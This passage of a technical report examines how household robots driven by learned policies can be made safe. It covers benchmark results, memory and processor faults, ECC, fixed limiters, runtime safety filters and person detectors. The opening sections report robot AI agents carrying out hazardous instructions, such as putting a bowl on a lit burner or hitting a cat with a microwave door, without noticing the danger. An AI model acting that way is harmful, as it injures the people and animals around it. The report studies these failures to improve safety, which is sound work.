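| Gemini 4 Argon | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 | 92.7 |
| π0.5 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 19.0 | – |
| π0.5 with extra training | 0.0 | 65.4 | 34.6 | – |

Qwen3-VL-235B had by far the lowest harm rate of these models, but it declined in only 3.3 per cent of runs and failed at the task in most of the others. A robot that tries to put tissues on a lit burner but drops them on the way has not chosen a safe action, and the same model could be much more dangerous with a better grip.

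The two versions of π0.5 suggest how this can happen. Chang and colleagues trained one of them further on scripted demonstrations that contained no hazards and used the same kinds of objects and instructions as the test. That version completed more of the harmless tasks, and its harm rate rose from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent. Neither version ever stayed still. A review of the extra demonstrations for unsafe behaviour would have found nothing to remove.

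The VLM agents often failed to use what they knew. When asked, GPT-6 Astra recognised that closing a microwave with a cat in the way of the door was risky. While controlling the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but then hit it with the door. Across all twelve agents, about half of the harmful runs contained no mention of the victim or the danger. When no person or animal was at risk, as with a lit burner, the share was 70 per cent. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent, so better instructions can help, but only to a limited extent.

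The agents also caused harm more often when only the image revealed the danger, as in the hob example. They did so in 49.7 per cent of those runs, compared with 25.2 per cent when the original instruction stated the danger. All twelve agents did worse in the image-only runs. Two models from different developers might therefore miss the same hot ring, which limits the benefit to a manufacturer of using them as diverse channels.

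These results are good evidence that a model can carry out a dangerous instruction with no fault in its hardware, but weak evidence of how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary home. The researchers chose the scenes for their hazards, and the simulator has no heat or fire, so a dangerous arrangement counted as harm. The π0.5 versions had been adapted to a simulated arm and completed few of the tasks. Declining is the only safe response in LBJ-Bench, whereas the robot in the hob example could put the bowl somewhere else.

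Developers are beginning to test for such behaviour themselves. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 combines a VLA with a reasoning model that plans the task and calls the VLA to carry out each step. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced it together with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' detection of people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so the company does not present this ability as a protective function in the sense of the standards.

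## Memory and processor faults in the computer that runs the policy

The robot that set a bowl on a hot ring had a fault-free computer. Computer faults can also cause harm, because a changed bit in the weights or a wrong multiplication can alter where the arm goes. The hob example assumed that the robot's computer could run all the appliance self-tests, but those tests were designed for much smaller chips. The STM32 in the heater had 41 KB of program to check. A policy with three billion weights of two bytes each takes up 6 GB, about 140,000 times as much.

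### Checking 6 GB of weights

The STM32 library adds 64 bytes to its CRC every 10 ms. At that rate, one pass through the weights would take almost 11 days.

A robot's computer can check its memory much faster, up to the speed at which the memory delivers data. NVIDIA gives this speed as 273 GB a second for IGX Thor, its computer for robots with safety functions, and 102 GB a second for the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small $249 module. The March C- test needs ten operations for each memory cell, so it moves ten times as much data as a CRC.

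| Check | Data to move | At 273 GB/s | At 102 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CRC pass over the weights | 6 GB | 22 ms | 59 ms |
| One March C- test of the same memory | 60 GB | 220 ms | 590 ms |

The CRC would seem fast enough if the memory did nothing else, since a robot hand moving at one metre a second covers about 2 cm in 22 ms and 6 cm in 59 ms. But the policy needs the same memory to run. If the maker spread each CRC pass over half a second, it would use about 4 per cent of the faster memory's bandwidth, or 12 per cent of the slower one's. The hand could then travel half a metre before the CRC detected a changed bit, whereas the heater's limit chip had four minutes for its check.

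A single 32-bit remainder would not be enough for Class C because it can miss two wrong bits that are about 4.3 billion places apart, and the 6 GB of weights contain 48 billion bits. The maker would have to divide the weights into at least 12 blocks, each with its own remainder.

March tests overwrite the memory, so the policy would have to pause or use a copy of its weights during the test. They are more practical at start-up, when testing all 128 GB of IGX Thor's memory would take at least 4.7 seconds. Walkpat, the Class C test that rereads all the other cells after changing one, would take about 17 years to test 6 GB as a single block, or 22 seconds in blocks of 256 bytes.

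None of this checks the network's intermediate results. They change with every camera image, so there is no correct remainder to compare them with.

### What one changed bit does

Many networks store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits form the number *E* and the fraction bits form *F*, a positive weight has the value 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128). For 0.5, *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and *F* is 0.

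| Bit that changes | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

According to *TrainSDC* (2026), if the exponent bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), changing bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. For the highest bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights in a typical network, so a fault there almost always makes the weight enormous.

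Robot makers often store weights as eight-bit integers to save memory and power. The computer recovers each weight by multiplying its integer by a scale shared across a whole row of weights. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 is stored as the integer 50. Changing one bit of that integer makes the weight wrong, but not enormous. Changing the bit worth 64 gives 1.14, and changing the sign bit gives −0.78.

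### Experiments with injected faults

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on VLAs in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, completed 88 per cent of simulated tasks with intact eight-bit weights and 80 per cent after 300 random bit flips. On a real arm, a version of π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults and 16 of 20 with simulated random flips, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures measure task completion, not harm. Flips that an attacker selects do far more damage, so protecting the weights is also a matter of security.

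Flipping a single top exponent bit in another version of OpenVLA, which used bfloat16, changed the robot's action by 38 per cent of its usual size. Ten or more random flips produced NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an undefined result. A program can easily check for NaN and stop the arm, but a 38 per cent error is harder to catch because the movement may still look ordinary.

Faults can also occur during a calculation. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. They tested six language models with up to 3.2 billion weights, each in 4,000 runs. One fault disturbed 21.7 per cent of runs on average. Eight faults disturbed 85.6 per cent, almost exactly the 85.9 per cent (1 − 0.783⁸) expected if each fault acted independently.

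A disturbed run either crashed or finished with a wrong output and no warning (a silent error). For most bit positions, crashes were far more common. Changing a low-order bit caused a silent error in less than 1 per cent of runs, but changing the top exponent bit did so in up to 24 per cent. In one case, that change turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Crashes are the easier problem for a robot because a watchdog can detect them, whereas the wrong output from a silent error reaches the arm.

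A fault in a weight also lasts longer than a fault in a calculation. The calculation fault affects one step, but the changed weight affects every later step and, in a robot, would remain until someone reloaded the weights. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one bit flip at a time into three language models on 13 tasks. On a set of programming problems, the models' average score was 42.4 per cent without faults. When a fault occurred while the models were processing the problem, the average fell to 40.2 per cent for a calculation fault and 38.2 per cent for a weight fault.

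How much an error matters also depends on where in the system it occurs. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, studied an agent that plays the game Minecraft. A language model plans the subtasks and a smaller network controls each step, an arrangement much like the two networks in π0.7. The planner's success rate collapsed when about one bit in 50 million was wrong, while the controller withstood errors until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong. The controller chooses a new action at every step, so it can correct a bad one, but a wrong plan misdirects hundreds of steps.

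This is only partly reassuring for a real robot, because a wrong step in Minecraft usually just wastes a little time. A real arm that follows one wrong chunk for 0.3 seconds at 1 metre per second moves 30 cm, and the next chunk can't undo a collision that happens along the way.

Single bit flips may also be a poor model of a broken processor. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults produced zeros, infinities or NaN. When bits flipped, usually more than one did, and the errors followed regular patterns across neighbouring results. So although the studies above show which bits matter most, they don't establish how often a faulty robot computer would move an arm dangerously.

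### Error-correcting memory

A CRC finds a wrong weight only when the check reaches it, which may be after the policy has used it. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory checks data every time the processor reads it, so it can detect an error before the policy uses the wrong value.

Four data bits and three check bits are enough to show the principle. The first check bit covers data bits 1, 2 and 4, the second covers bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third covers bits 2, 3 and 4. Each check bit is 1 if its group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the data 1101, the check bits are 1, 0 and 0. If bit 2 changes, the data become 1001, and recalculating the check bits gives 0, 0 and 1. The first and third now differ from the stored values. Bit 2 is the only data bit that is in the first and third groups but not the second, so the memory controller can identify it as the faulty bit and change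 it back.

NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)* describes the error-correcting code (ECC) that protects memory in the IGX Thor computer. The code adds two check bytes to each group of 32 data bytes, which lets the computer correct one wrong bit in the group or detect two. In one mode, the check bytes take up a sixteenth of the memory, or 8 of 128 GB. The computer also scans the memory in the background to correct single-bit errors before a second error in the same group makes them uncorrectable.

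After a double error, the computer resets and stops using that part of the memory. During the reset, the brakes and gripper must hold their position without the computer so that the arm does not drop its load.

The start-up CRC would still be needed with ECC, because after an interrupted update the memory would calculate correct check bytes even for a mixture of old and new weights. Makers also have to test the response to memory errors. In the Texas Instruments application note *DDR Inline ECC Error Injection and Validation Guide*, Meng warns that switching on ECC does not show that a system detects, reports and handles faults correctly, and recommends injecting errors on purpose.

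Cheaper robot computers may lack this protection. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, the only computer in the Jetson Orin series that supports ECC memory is the industrial version of AGX Orin. On its *Jetson Safety Extension* page, NVIDIA announces that it has discontinued its safety software for Jetson computers and now offers functional safety on IGX.

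### Checking the processor

ECC memory can't detect a wrong multiplication. One remedy is lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs. Lockstep has the same limits as the burner control's two identical channels, but it finds faults sooner because it compares every step instead of only the final result.

Lockstep suits small processors, but running the GPU in lockstep would roughly double the hardware and power needed for the robot's largest calculations. *ReaLM* (2025) rates such duplication high for error detection but low for hardware efficiency.

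Another method needs less computation and adds a checksum to the arithmetic. Networks mostly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the weights are (1, 2) in the first row and (3, 4) in the second, and the input is (5, 6). The results are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 56. The processor can also add up each column first, which gives the row (4, 6), and multiply that row by the input: 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a fault turned 17 into 19, the totals would differ. A table with 4,000 rows needs only one extra row for this check. Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the check has to ignore small differences. Xie and colleagues caution that correcting an error often means repeating the calculation, which may take too long for a robot.

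Built-in self-tests use circuits on the chip to check its memory and logic for permanent faults, so engineers do not have to write a test routine for every register. Microchip built such tests into the SAMA7G5, a larger processor than a typical appliance microcontroller, partly to make Class B certification easier. NVIDIA's *IST* page describes a test for the company's car computers that is designed to cover more than 90 per cent of faults. The test takes full control of the chip and runs when the driver switches the car on.

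IGX Thor has a similar test. A robot could not run it while moving its arm, but could run it whenever it charged. With one charge a day, the tests would be 24 hours apart, which is also the interval between the first and second faults in a Class C assessment. Between tests, the robot would depend on its other checks.

### Safety processors and certification

The usual self-tests are easiest to apply to a small processor, and several robot computers now include one for safety. IGX Thor has a "safety island", a group of processors on the main chip with their own memory, power supply and clocks. Its circuit board also has a separate safety microcontroller. Both collect error signals from the rest of the computer and can start a safety response, such as stopping the robot. Their independence matters because a GPU with a failed power supply cannot reliably report its own failure.

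NVIDIA's safety brief of June 2026 makes different claims for different parts:

- For random hardware faults, the Thor chip meets the requirements of ASIL B, the second of four levels in the car standard ISO 26262. It is "compatible up to" SIL 2 in IEC 61508, or SIL 3 for the safety island.
- For systematic faults, the hardware and software development processes comply with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, the highest level, and are compatible up to SIL 3.

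"Compatible" is a weaker word than "meets", and "up to" does not specify the level of a finished robot. NVIDIA inspects how a manufacturer has integrated the computer, but the manufacturer must then get final certification from an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions. Qualcomm's *IQ10 Series*, the product page for a competing robot processor, advertises "up to SIL-3" for the safety island, not for the processor that runs the network.

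NVIDIA's brief lists IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 among the standards its guidance for designers addresses, but not IEC 60730-1 or IEC 60335-1. A SIL does not convert into a software class, so the maker of a household robot would still have to go through the appliance fault table row by row. ECC could address the memory rows, and built-in tests and lockstep could address many of the processor rows. The hardest row to satisfy would probably be the Class C requirement to detect wrong instruction execution on the GPU while the arm is moving. The maker could avoid this requirement if the robot's safety did not depend on the GPU.

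## Fixed limits around a learned policy

The room heater did not need a perfect thermostat, because a bimetal disc cut the current whenever the element got too hot. A robot maker can likewise let the learned policy choose the movements while a small conventional device, here called the limiter, keeps speed, force, reach and temperature within fixed limits. If the limiter prevents every hazard by itself, nobody relies on the policy for safety, and the policy is Class A like the heater's thermostat.

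### The case for Class A

Engineers can check a limiter much more thoroughly than a learned policy. A speed limiter compares two numbers, so a reviewer can trace it from the requirement to the code, and a tester can try speeds across the whole range. Reviewers and testers can't do this for a policy with five billion weights.

A fixed limit also works regardless of why the policy proposes a dangerous movement. The cause could be a gap in the training data, a changed bit in the graphics processor or weights that an attacker has altered.

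Testing becomes simpler too. A test house short-circuits the heater's thermostat to see whether the disc protects the heater by itself. For the robot, it could disconnect the policy and send the limiter the worst possible commands, such as full speed towards a wall. If the limiter handles all of them, new weights cannot make the robot exceed its limits, and the maker can retrain the policy without repeating these tests. The 2007 interpretation sheet supports this because it calls for a new evaluation only if a software change can influence the tests involving protective circuits.

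All of this applies only to hazards that the limiter can detect, and only if the policy cannot interfere with it.

### Separating the policy from the limiter

Under the 2025 *Amendment 1* to IEC 60335-1, software separation can be physical, with the limiter on its own processor, or virtual, with partitioned software on a shared one. Either way, the policy and the limiter interact through defined data interfaces.

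The amendment defines non-safety-related software as software "used for functional purposes", almost the same words that the 2007 sheet used for Class A. For a robot's policy to meet this definition, several things would have to be true:

- The limiter prevents the hazard even if the policy keeps sending the worst possible command.
- Every command to the motors goes through the limiter.
- The policy cannot change the limits, overwrite the limiter's memory or use up its processor time.
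- The limiter's measurements do not depend on the policy.
- The limiter meets the requirements for protective software, including self-tests.

A learned policy can delay the limiter if both run on the same processor. Suppose the limiter should run every 10 milliseconds (ms) and the policy takes 180 ms to calculate its next movements. If the policy blocks the processor for that long, the limiter misses 18 checks, and a hand moving at one metre a second travels 18 cm without a check.

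Chip makers offer hardware for this purpose. On the STMicroelectronics STM32MP1 processor, the safety function runs on a small core with its own memory, while other software, such as Linux, runs on two faster cores. For single-core chips, Renesas describes a method in which the core switches between two states, and the tasks and interrupts of each state are isolated from the other's. A robot's policy usually needs a much larger computer anyway, so the robot's maker can put the limiter on a separate microcontroller and let the policy send it only movement requests.

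Separating safety software from other software also affects updates. According to UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, the security requirements for downloads extend to software unrelated to safety if the maker has not partitioned it from the safety software. Safe operation must not depend on remote communication, so a robot could run its policy in a data centre only if its limiter worked without the connection.

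The limiter's class depends partly on how often the policy outputs dangerous movements. If the policy did this only after a fault, the limiter would resemble the heater's second chip and would be Class B under the 2007 test. If the policy often does this in ordinary use, the limiter's failure alone can cause harm, so the limiter is Class C.

### Pass, reduce or stop

A limiter for a robot arm could repeat these steps every 10 ms:

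1. The policy proposes a movement.
2. The limiter reads the joint sensors and calculates the position and speed of the robot's hand.
3. It calculates the highest speed at which the hand could still stop in time.
4. It passes the command if the proposed speed is lower, and otherwise reduces the speed or stops the arm.
5. It also stops the arm if a command is missing or the sensor readings make no sense.

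The hand keeps moving at speed *v* during the reaction time *t* and then brakes with deceleration *a*, so its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). With a speed of 1 metre per second (m/s), a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres.

If the hand is a distance *d* from a forbidden area, solving the same formula for speed gives a maximum of √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*. Suppose the policy outputs a velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the edge of the permitted area, and the arm has a general speed limit of 1 m/s.

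| Distance left | Highest permitted speed | Limiter's response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 1 m/s | Pass the command |
| 10 cm | 0.62 m/s | Reduce the speed to 0.62 m/s |
| 2 cm | 0.17 m/s | Reduce the speed to 0.17 m/s |
| 0 cm | 0 m/s | Stop |

This limit on reach needs only joint sensors and a few lines of arithmetic. Protecting people also requires a sensor that measures their distance. An arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including the reaction time. In that time, the arm travels 20 cm and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 42 cm, so the limiter has to react when they are 62 cm apart. In a small kitchen, that would interrupt the robot constantly. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, the distance falls to 24 cm, so a slower robot could work much closer to people.

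### Which hazards a limiter can measure

Some household hazards involve a quantity that a simple sensor can measure, but others depend on what an object is, who it is for or what will happen to it later.

| Hazard | What a sensor can measure | Can a fixed limit prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone hard | Speed, distance, contact force | Largely |
| The gripper crushes a finger | Gripping force | Yes |
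| The robot drives down the stairs | Distance to the floor ahead | Yes |
| The robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot hob | Surface temperature | Yes, but it also blocks harmless actions |
| The robot mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner | Chlorine gas, once it has formed | Too late |
| The robot leaves a toy on the stairs | Nothing that distinguishes it from tidying | No |
| The robot brings someone the wrong medicine | Nothing that distinguishes it from the right one | No |

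The bowl is a borderline case. With an infrared thermometer in the wrist, the limiter could keep the gripper closed above any surface hotter than 60 °C. This would protect the bowl, but the robot could no longer put a saucepan back on the hob. A metal detector in the gripper could distinguish a steel pan from a plastic bowl, but not from a sealed tin of soup, which can burst when heated. Each exception requires the limiter to detect more about the object, until it is no longer a simple device.

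There is no such sensor for medicine. Two packets of tablets can have the same size and weight, and choosing the right one requires checking the label against the person's prescription. The maker could bar the arm from the medicine cabinet, but that works only if people keep their medicine there.

If the robot handles medicine and nothing else checks its choice, people rely on the policy for safety, so the policy is not Class A. This applies to the whole network, because nobody can separate the weights that handle medicine from the rest, as a programmer could by putting ordinary code in its own module. To keep the policy in Class A, the maker would have to exclude the task, give it to a separate system or add another protective function. The case for Class A is therefore strong for a robot with a narrow range of tasks and weak for one that does general housework.

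### Experiments with runtime safety filters

Researchers have built more ambitious limiters, called runtime safety filters, which keep an arm away from particular objects. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests one with π0.5 in simulation and on the SO-101, a small tabletop arm.

At the start of each run, a vision-language model names the object that the robot should not disturb. A second network finds it in the camera images, and a program fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Twenty times a second, the filter searches for the movement closest to the policy's command that keeps the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. In simplified form, the limit on approach speed is proportional to the gap, so the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s when the gap is 10 cm and 0.1 m/s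 when it is 1 cm.

The filter's calculation takes about 2 ms on a laptop's main processor, while the policy takes 177 ms on the graphics processor to produce its next ten commands. The filter can therefore check every command without noticeably slowing the robot.

The real arm attempted four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, with a bottle or box in the way. It touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task in 13 runs without the filter and 11 with it. The sample is small, and a person moved the obstacle by hand, so the conditions varied between runs.

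The simulations provide more evidence. The table gives Agarwal's results in per cent. The last column follows from the other three.

| Test | Disturbed the object | Completed the task | Completed it without disturbing the object | Left the object alone but did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving object, no filter | 65.6 | 62.9 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Moving object, filter | 27.3 | 61.4 | 50.4 | 22.3 |
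| Still object, no filter | 83.4 | 60.0 | 15.1 | 1.5 |
| Still object, filter | 27.0 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 21.3 |

The first two rows average six conditions, including one in which the object stayed still. A displacement of just over 1 mm counted as a disturbance. If only runs with recorded contact between robot and object count, the rate in these six conditions fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent.

The filter clearly helps, but people could not rely on a protective function that fails in more than a tenth of runs. Total completion hardly changed, so the last column does not mean that the filter blocked a fifth of all tasks. Without the filter, the robot would probably have failed in many of the runs in that column anyway, and hit the object as well.

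A filter can even help the robot complete its task, because a collision may knock over something the robot needs. *VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, an earlier filter that protects only the area around the gripper, and reported that it raised task completion from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent in one setting and from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent in another. When Agarwal tested AEGIS with still objects and a different model for naming them, completion rose only from 60.0 to 64.9 per cent.

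**Missed hazards.** In 6 of 624 runs in one condition, Agarwal's filter protected the wrong object because the vision-language model had given it a plausible but incorrect name. In the same condition, the robot disturbed the object in 22.4 per cent of runs with the ordinary filter and in 18.4 per cent when the filter knew the object's exact shape and movement, so better information would not prevent every collision. The remaining collisions may occur partly because the filter does not cover the elbow and upper arm and only approximates how the other parts will move.

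Fast-moving objects are another weakness, because the filter updates an object's position only every quarter of a second. The simulated objects moved at 5 cm a second, or about 1 cm between updates, but a person's hand moving at 1 m a second would cover 25 cm. In a separate test, the filter lost almost three-quarters of its benefit when the object had moved 5 cm from its assumed position.

*VLPSA* (2026) points out that a single ellipsoid fits hollow shapes poorly and can leave the robot with no permitted movement. An ellipsoid around an open cupboard, for instance, also fills the space inside, so the robot could never put a plate there. In Agarwal's system, the policy can make this worse by continuing to direct the robot towards the same forbidden place, because it does not see the filter's corrections until it produces its next set of commands.

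*VLPSA* proposes a filter for the whole body, but its simulations supplied the correct identity of each obstacle. They therefore test whether the filter avoids a known obstacle, not whether it would recognise one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows that this difference matters. Its filters, which take their constraints from written instructions, completed more tasks when given the true state of the scene than when working from images and text. With images and text, collision rates remained high on two tasks, one involving grabbing and the other wiping.

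Some filters also depend on the policy they are meant to check. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's internal attention to identify the object the robot is about to pick up, then stops treating that object as an obstacle, since the robot has to touch it. But if the policy has mistaken a glass of hot tea for an empty cup, the filter would let the gripper close on it. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) goes further by training a network to act as the filter for a robot that moves around people.

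These designs weaken the argument for Class A. Engineers could review the arithmetic in Agarwal's filter like any conventional program, but two neural networks determine which object the filter protects. If people relied on the filter for safety, those networks would be safety-related software even if the policy was not. Limits on speed, force and reach avoid this problem because they do not require the robot to recognise anything.

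### When stopping is dangerous

Unlike a heater or a floor cleaner, a household robot may become more dangerous when a limiter stops it.

A two-legged robot needs power to stand, so it can fall on a child or a pet if the limiter cuts the supply. If the centre of mass of a 60 kg robot drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 470 joules, roughly two-thirds of the kinetic energy of a 500 kg floor cleaner moving at 6 km/h.

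Springs can close a robot arm's brakes when the power fails, so the arm stays up. If the arm is carrying a pan of hot oil, the gripper also has to keep hold of the handle. A gripper that stays closed without power protects the people below the pan, but it would keep hold of a trapped finger too.

The stop itself can cause harm by spilling oil from a pan. When a pan slows down at 5 m/s², the oil's surface tilts by about 27 degrees, so in a pan 24 cm across the oil could rise by 6 cm at the front. Braking at 1 m/s² would reduce the rise to 1.2 cm, but from 1 m/s the arm would then need 60 cm to stop instead of 20. The maker can solve both problems by limiting the speed to 0.25 m/s, at which the arm stops in less than 6 cm even with gentle braking.

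If no movement satisfies all its constraints, Agarwal's filter lets the policy's original command through. A protective function should not do this, but stopping the arm would not always be safe, because a moving object can run into it. Agarwal suggests safe fallback behaviour as future work.

One solution is to lower the robot or its load under control before switching the robot off. A legged robot could bend its knees and sit down within two seconds. An arm could lower the pan until a force sensor shows that something else is carrying the weight. This resembles the floor cleaner's category 1 stop.

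Controlled lowering makes the limiter more complicated. It needs a working battery, motors, joint sensors and program at a moment when one of them may have failed. The lowering program is therefore also protective software. It needs its own self-tests and should not run on the policy's computer. As a backup, a relay could short-circuit the motor windings when the power fails. This makes the motors resist turning, so the legs fold more slowly without any program, although the robot may still topple sideways. The arm also needs a suitable place to set down the pan, and a force sensor cannot distinguish a stone worktop from a plastic tray.

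Makers can also build robots that do less harm when they fail. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright without power. If a legged robot weighs 25 kg and its centre of mass drops by 50 cm, the fall releases about 120 joules, a quarter as much as in the earlier example.

Weaker motors help in the same way, because a motor that cannot produce a dangerous force needs no software to limit it. They also make the robot less useful. If each of two fingers presses on a handle with 20 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the gripper can hold 2 × 0.3 × 20 = 12 newtons, or about 1.2 kg. It cannot lift a large pan of oil, which removes one hazard but also much of the robot's ability to cook. It can still lift a plastic bowl or a packet of tablets, so hazards involving light objects remain.

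## A learned person detector used as a safety function

A robot has to detect people to slow down for them. Conventional sensors such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something interrupts a beam, cannot distinguish a person from a delivery cart, but a neural network can. If a manufacturer relies on the network to stop the robot, the network performs a protective function.

### People and carts around a robot arm

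Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues are developing a person detector at a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich, which they describe in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026). The detector is meant for a robot arm in a production hall where workers walk about and driverless carts deliver goods. The arm has to stop for people but may keep working when a cart passes.

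Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one may be visible to another. A neural network marks the people and carts in the images. A conventional program also looks for movement, in case the network misses someone. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, an article on the same project, describes three zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed while people are in the first zone, slows down when someone enters the second and stops when someone enters the third.

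The researchers derived a target of PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, from a risk assessment. Their test set has 2,520 images with 7,532 people marked. The network missed 1,897 of them, or 25.2 per cent.

The researchers included difficult images, so the miss rate in ordinary work is probably lower. They group the dangerous situations they found into three types:

- something hides part of the person, such as a box they are carrying;
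- the person is in an unusual pose, for example bending down to tie a shoe;
- the person looks unfamiliar, for example in a fire protection suit.

### Combining nine images

Kurzidem and colleagues propose combining several consecutive images, so that the system overlooks a person only if the network misses them in every image. If the misses are independent, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.252⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is below 10⁻⁵, so they conclude that nine images would meet the target, but only if the network has no systematic errors.

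The three types of dangerous situation are systematic errors, so the condition does not hold. At ten images a second, someone who takes five seconds to tie a shoe appears in 50 nearly identical images. If the network misses the person in the first image, it will probably miss them in most of the others. If one in a hundred people who approach the arm is in a pose that the network always misses, the arm will fail to stop for at least one in a hundred of them, however many images the system combines.

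The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine images with the PL b limit, which applies to failures per hour. If people approach the arm ten times an hour and each approach counts as one group, the system would miss 4 × 10⁻⁵ approaches per hour, four times the limit. To meet the limit, it would need eleven images per group, even if misses were independent.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from the whole operation. For a system that detects signs while an aircraft taxis, it sets the allowed probability of missing a sign at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation and derives the permitted miss rate per image from that. For the robot arm, engineers could likewise limit the probability of missing a person per approach, then work out how many images they need.

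Combining nine images takes 0.9 seconds at ten images a second. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed Kurzidem and colleagues assume, covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the stopping zone has to be larger by that distance.

Stopping the arm when the network detects a person in any one of nine images also causes more false alarms. If the network mistakes a cart for a person in 1 per cent of images, independently each time, the arm would stop for 8.6 per cent of carts. Requiring two detections out of nine would reduce this to 0.3 per cent but raise the chance of missing a person from about 4 in a million to 113 in a million.

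The motion detector may help more than extra images because it works differently from the network. It can detect someone moving as they tie a shoe, even if the network does not recognise the pose. But both programs could miss a person who has fainted and is lying still in an unusual pose. The carts move too, so the system needs the network to determine which movements it can ignore. If the network classifies a crouching person as a cart, the motion detector may not help.

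Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes the demonstration as an assistance system used in addition to conventional protective measures such as light barriers, which the detector does not yet replace.

### Commercial detectors

The Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor, which stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone, had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c. Invanta calls NeuraSafe the first camera sensor of its kind to receive this certification. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier, and Brno Region, a regional website, says Invanta's sensors contain a neural network that distinguishes people from material.

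Invanta's announcement does not give a miss rate or test conditions. The certificate shows that an assessor accepted such a sensor, but not how often the sensor would miss someone tying a shoe. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether it performs better than the Fraunhofer detector, which has a published figure.

Other products and projects give the network less responsibility. According to New Equipment Digest's *Visionary AI-Assist Sensor Enables Precise Outdoor Detection of People and Objects* (2025), the German sensor maker SICK sells a system that recognises people and issues warnings, for use on mobile machines outdoors. DGUV's *Intelligent technical systems and the working environment* describes work on test methods for AI in machinery, including AI used as an assistance function.

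### Why a detector is easier to assess than a policy

A person detector only has to determine whether there is a person in the zone. People who label the images will nearly always agree on this, so a tester can count the detector's mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count for a robot told to tidy a kitchen, because it can do so in thousands of acceptable ways, and whether a movement is dangerous may depend on what a bottle contains or who lives in the house.

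The reaction is also simple for a fixed arm, which can usually just stop. The reaction for a walking robot is still unsettled. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that research on balance and falls aims to keep the robot upright or limit the damage, not to certify a protective stop.

A designer can also make the detector more cautious by lowering the confidence at which the network reports a person. This reduces misses and increases false alarms, which waste time but rarely hurt anyone. A household policy has no such setting, because making it less likely to put things on the hob might lead it to leave them on the floor, where someone could trip over them.

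Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one approach in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 representative approaches without a miss. At ten an hour, this would take one robot arm 3.4 years, or a hundred arms about 12 days. Testing a policy the same way would also require someone to judge whether each of its many different actions was safe.

### Usage levels and technology classes

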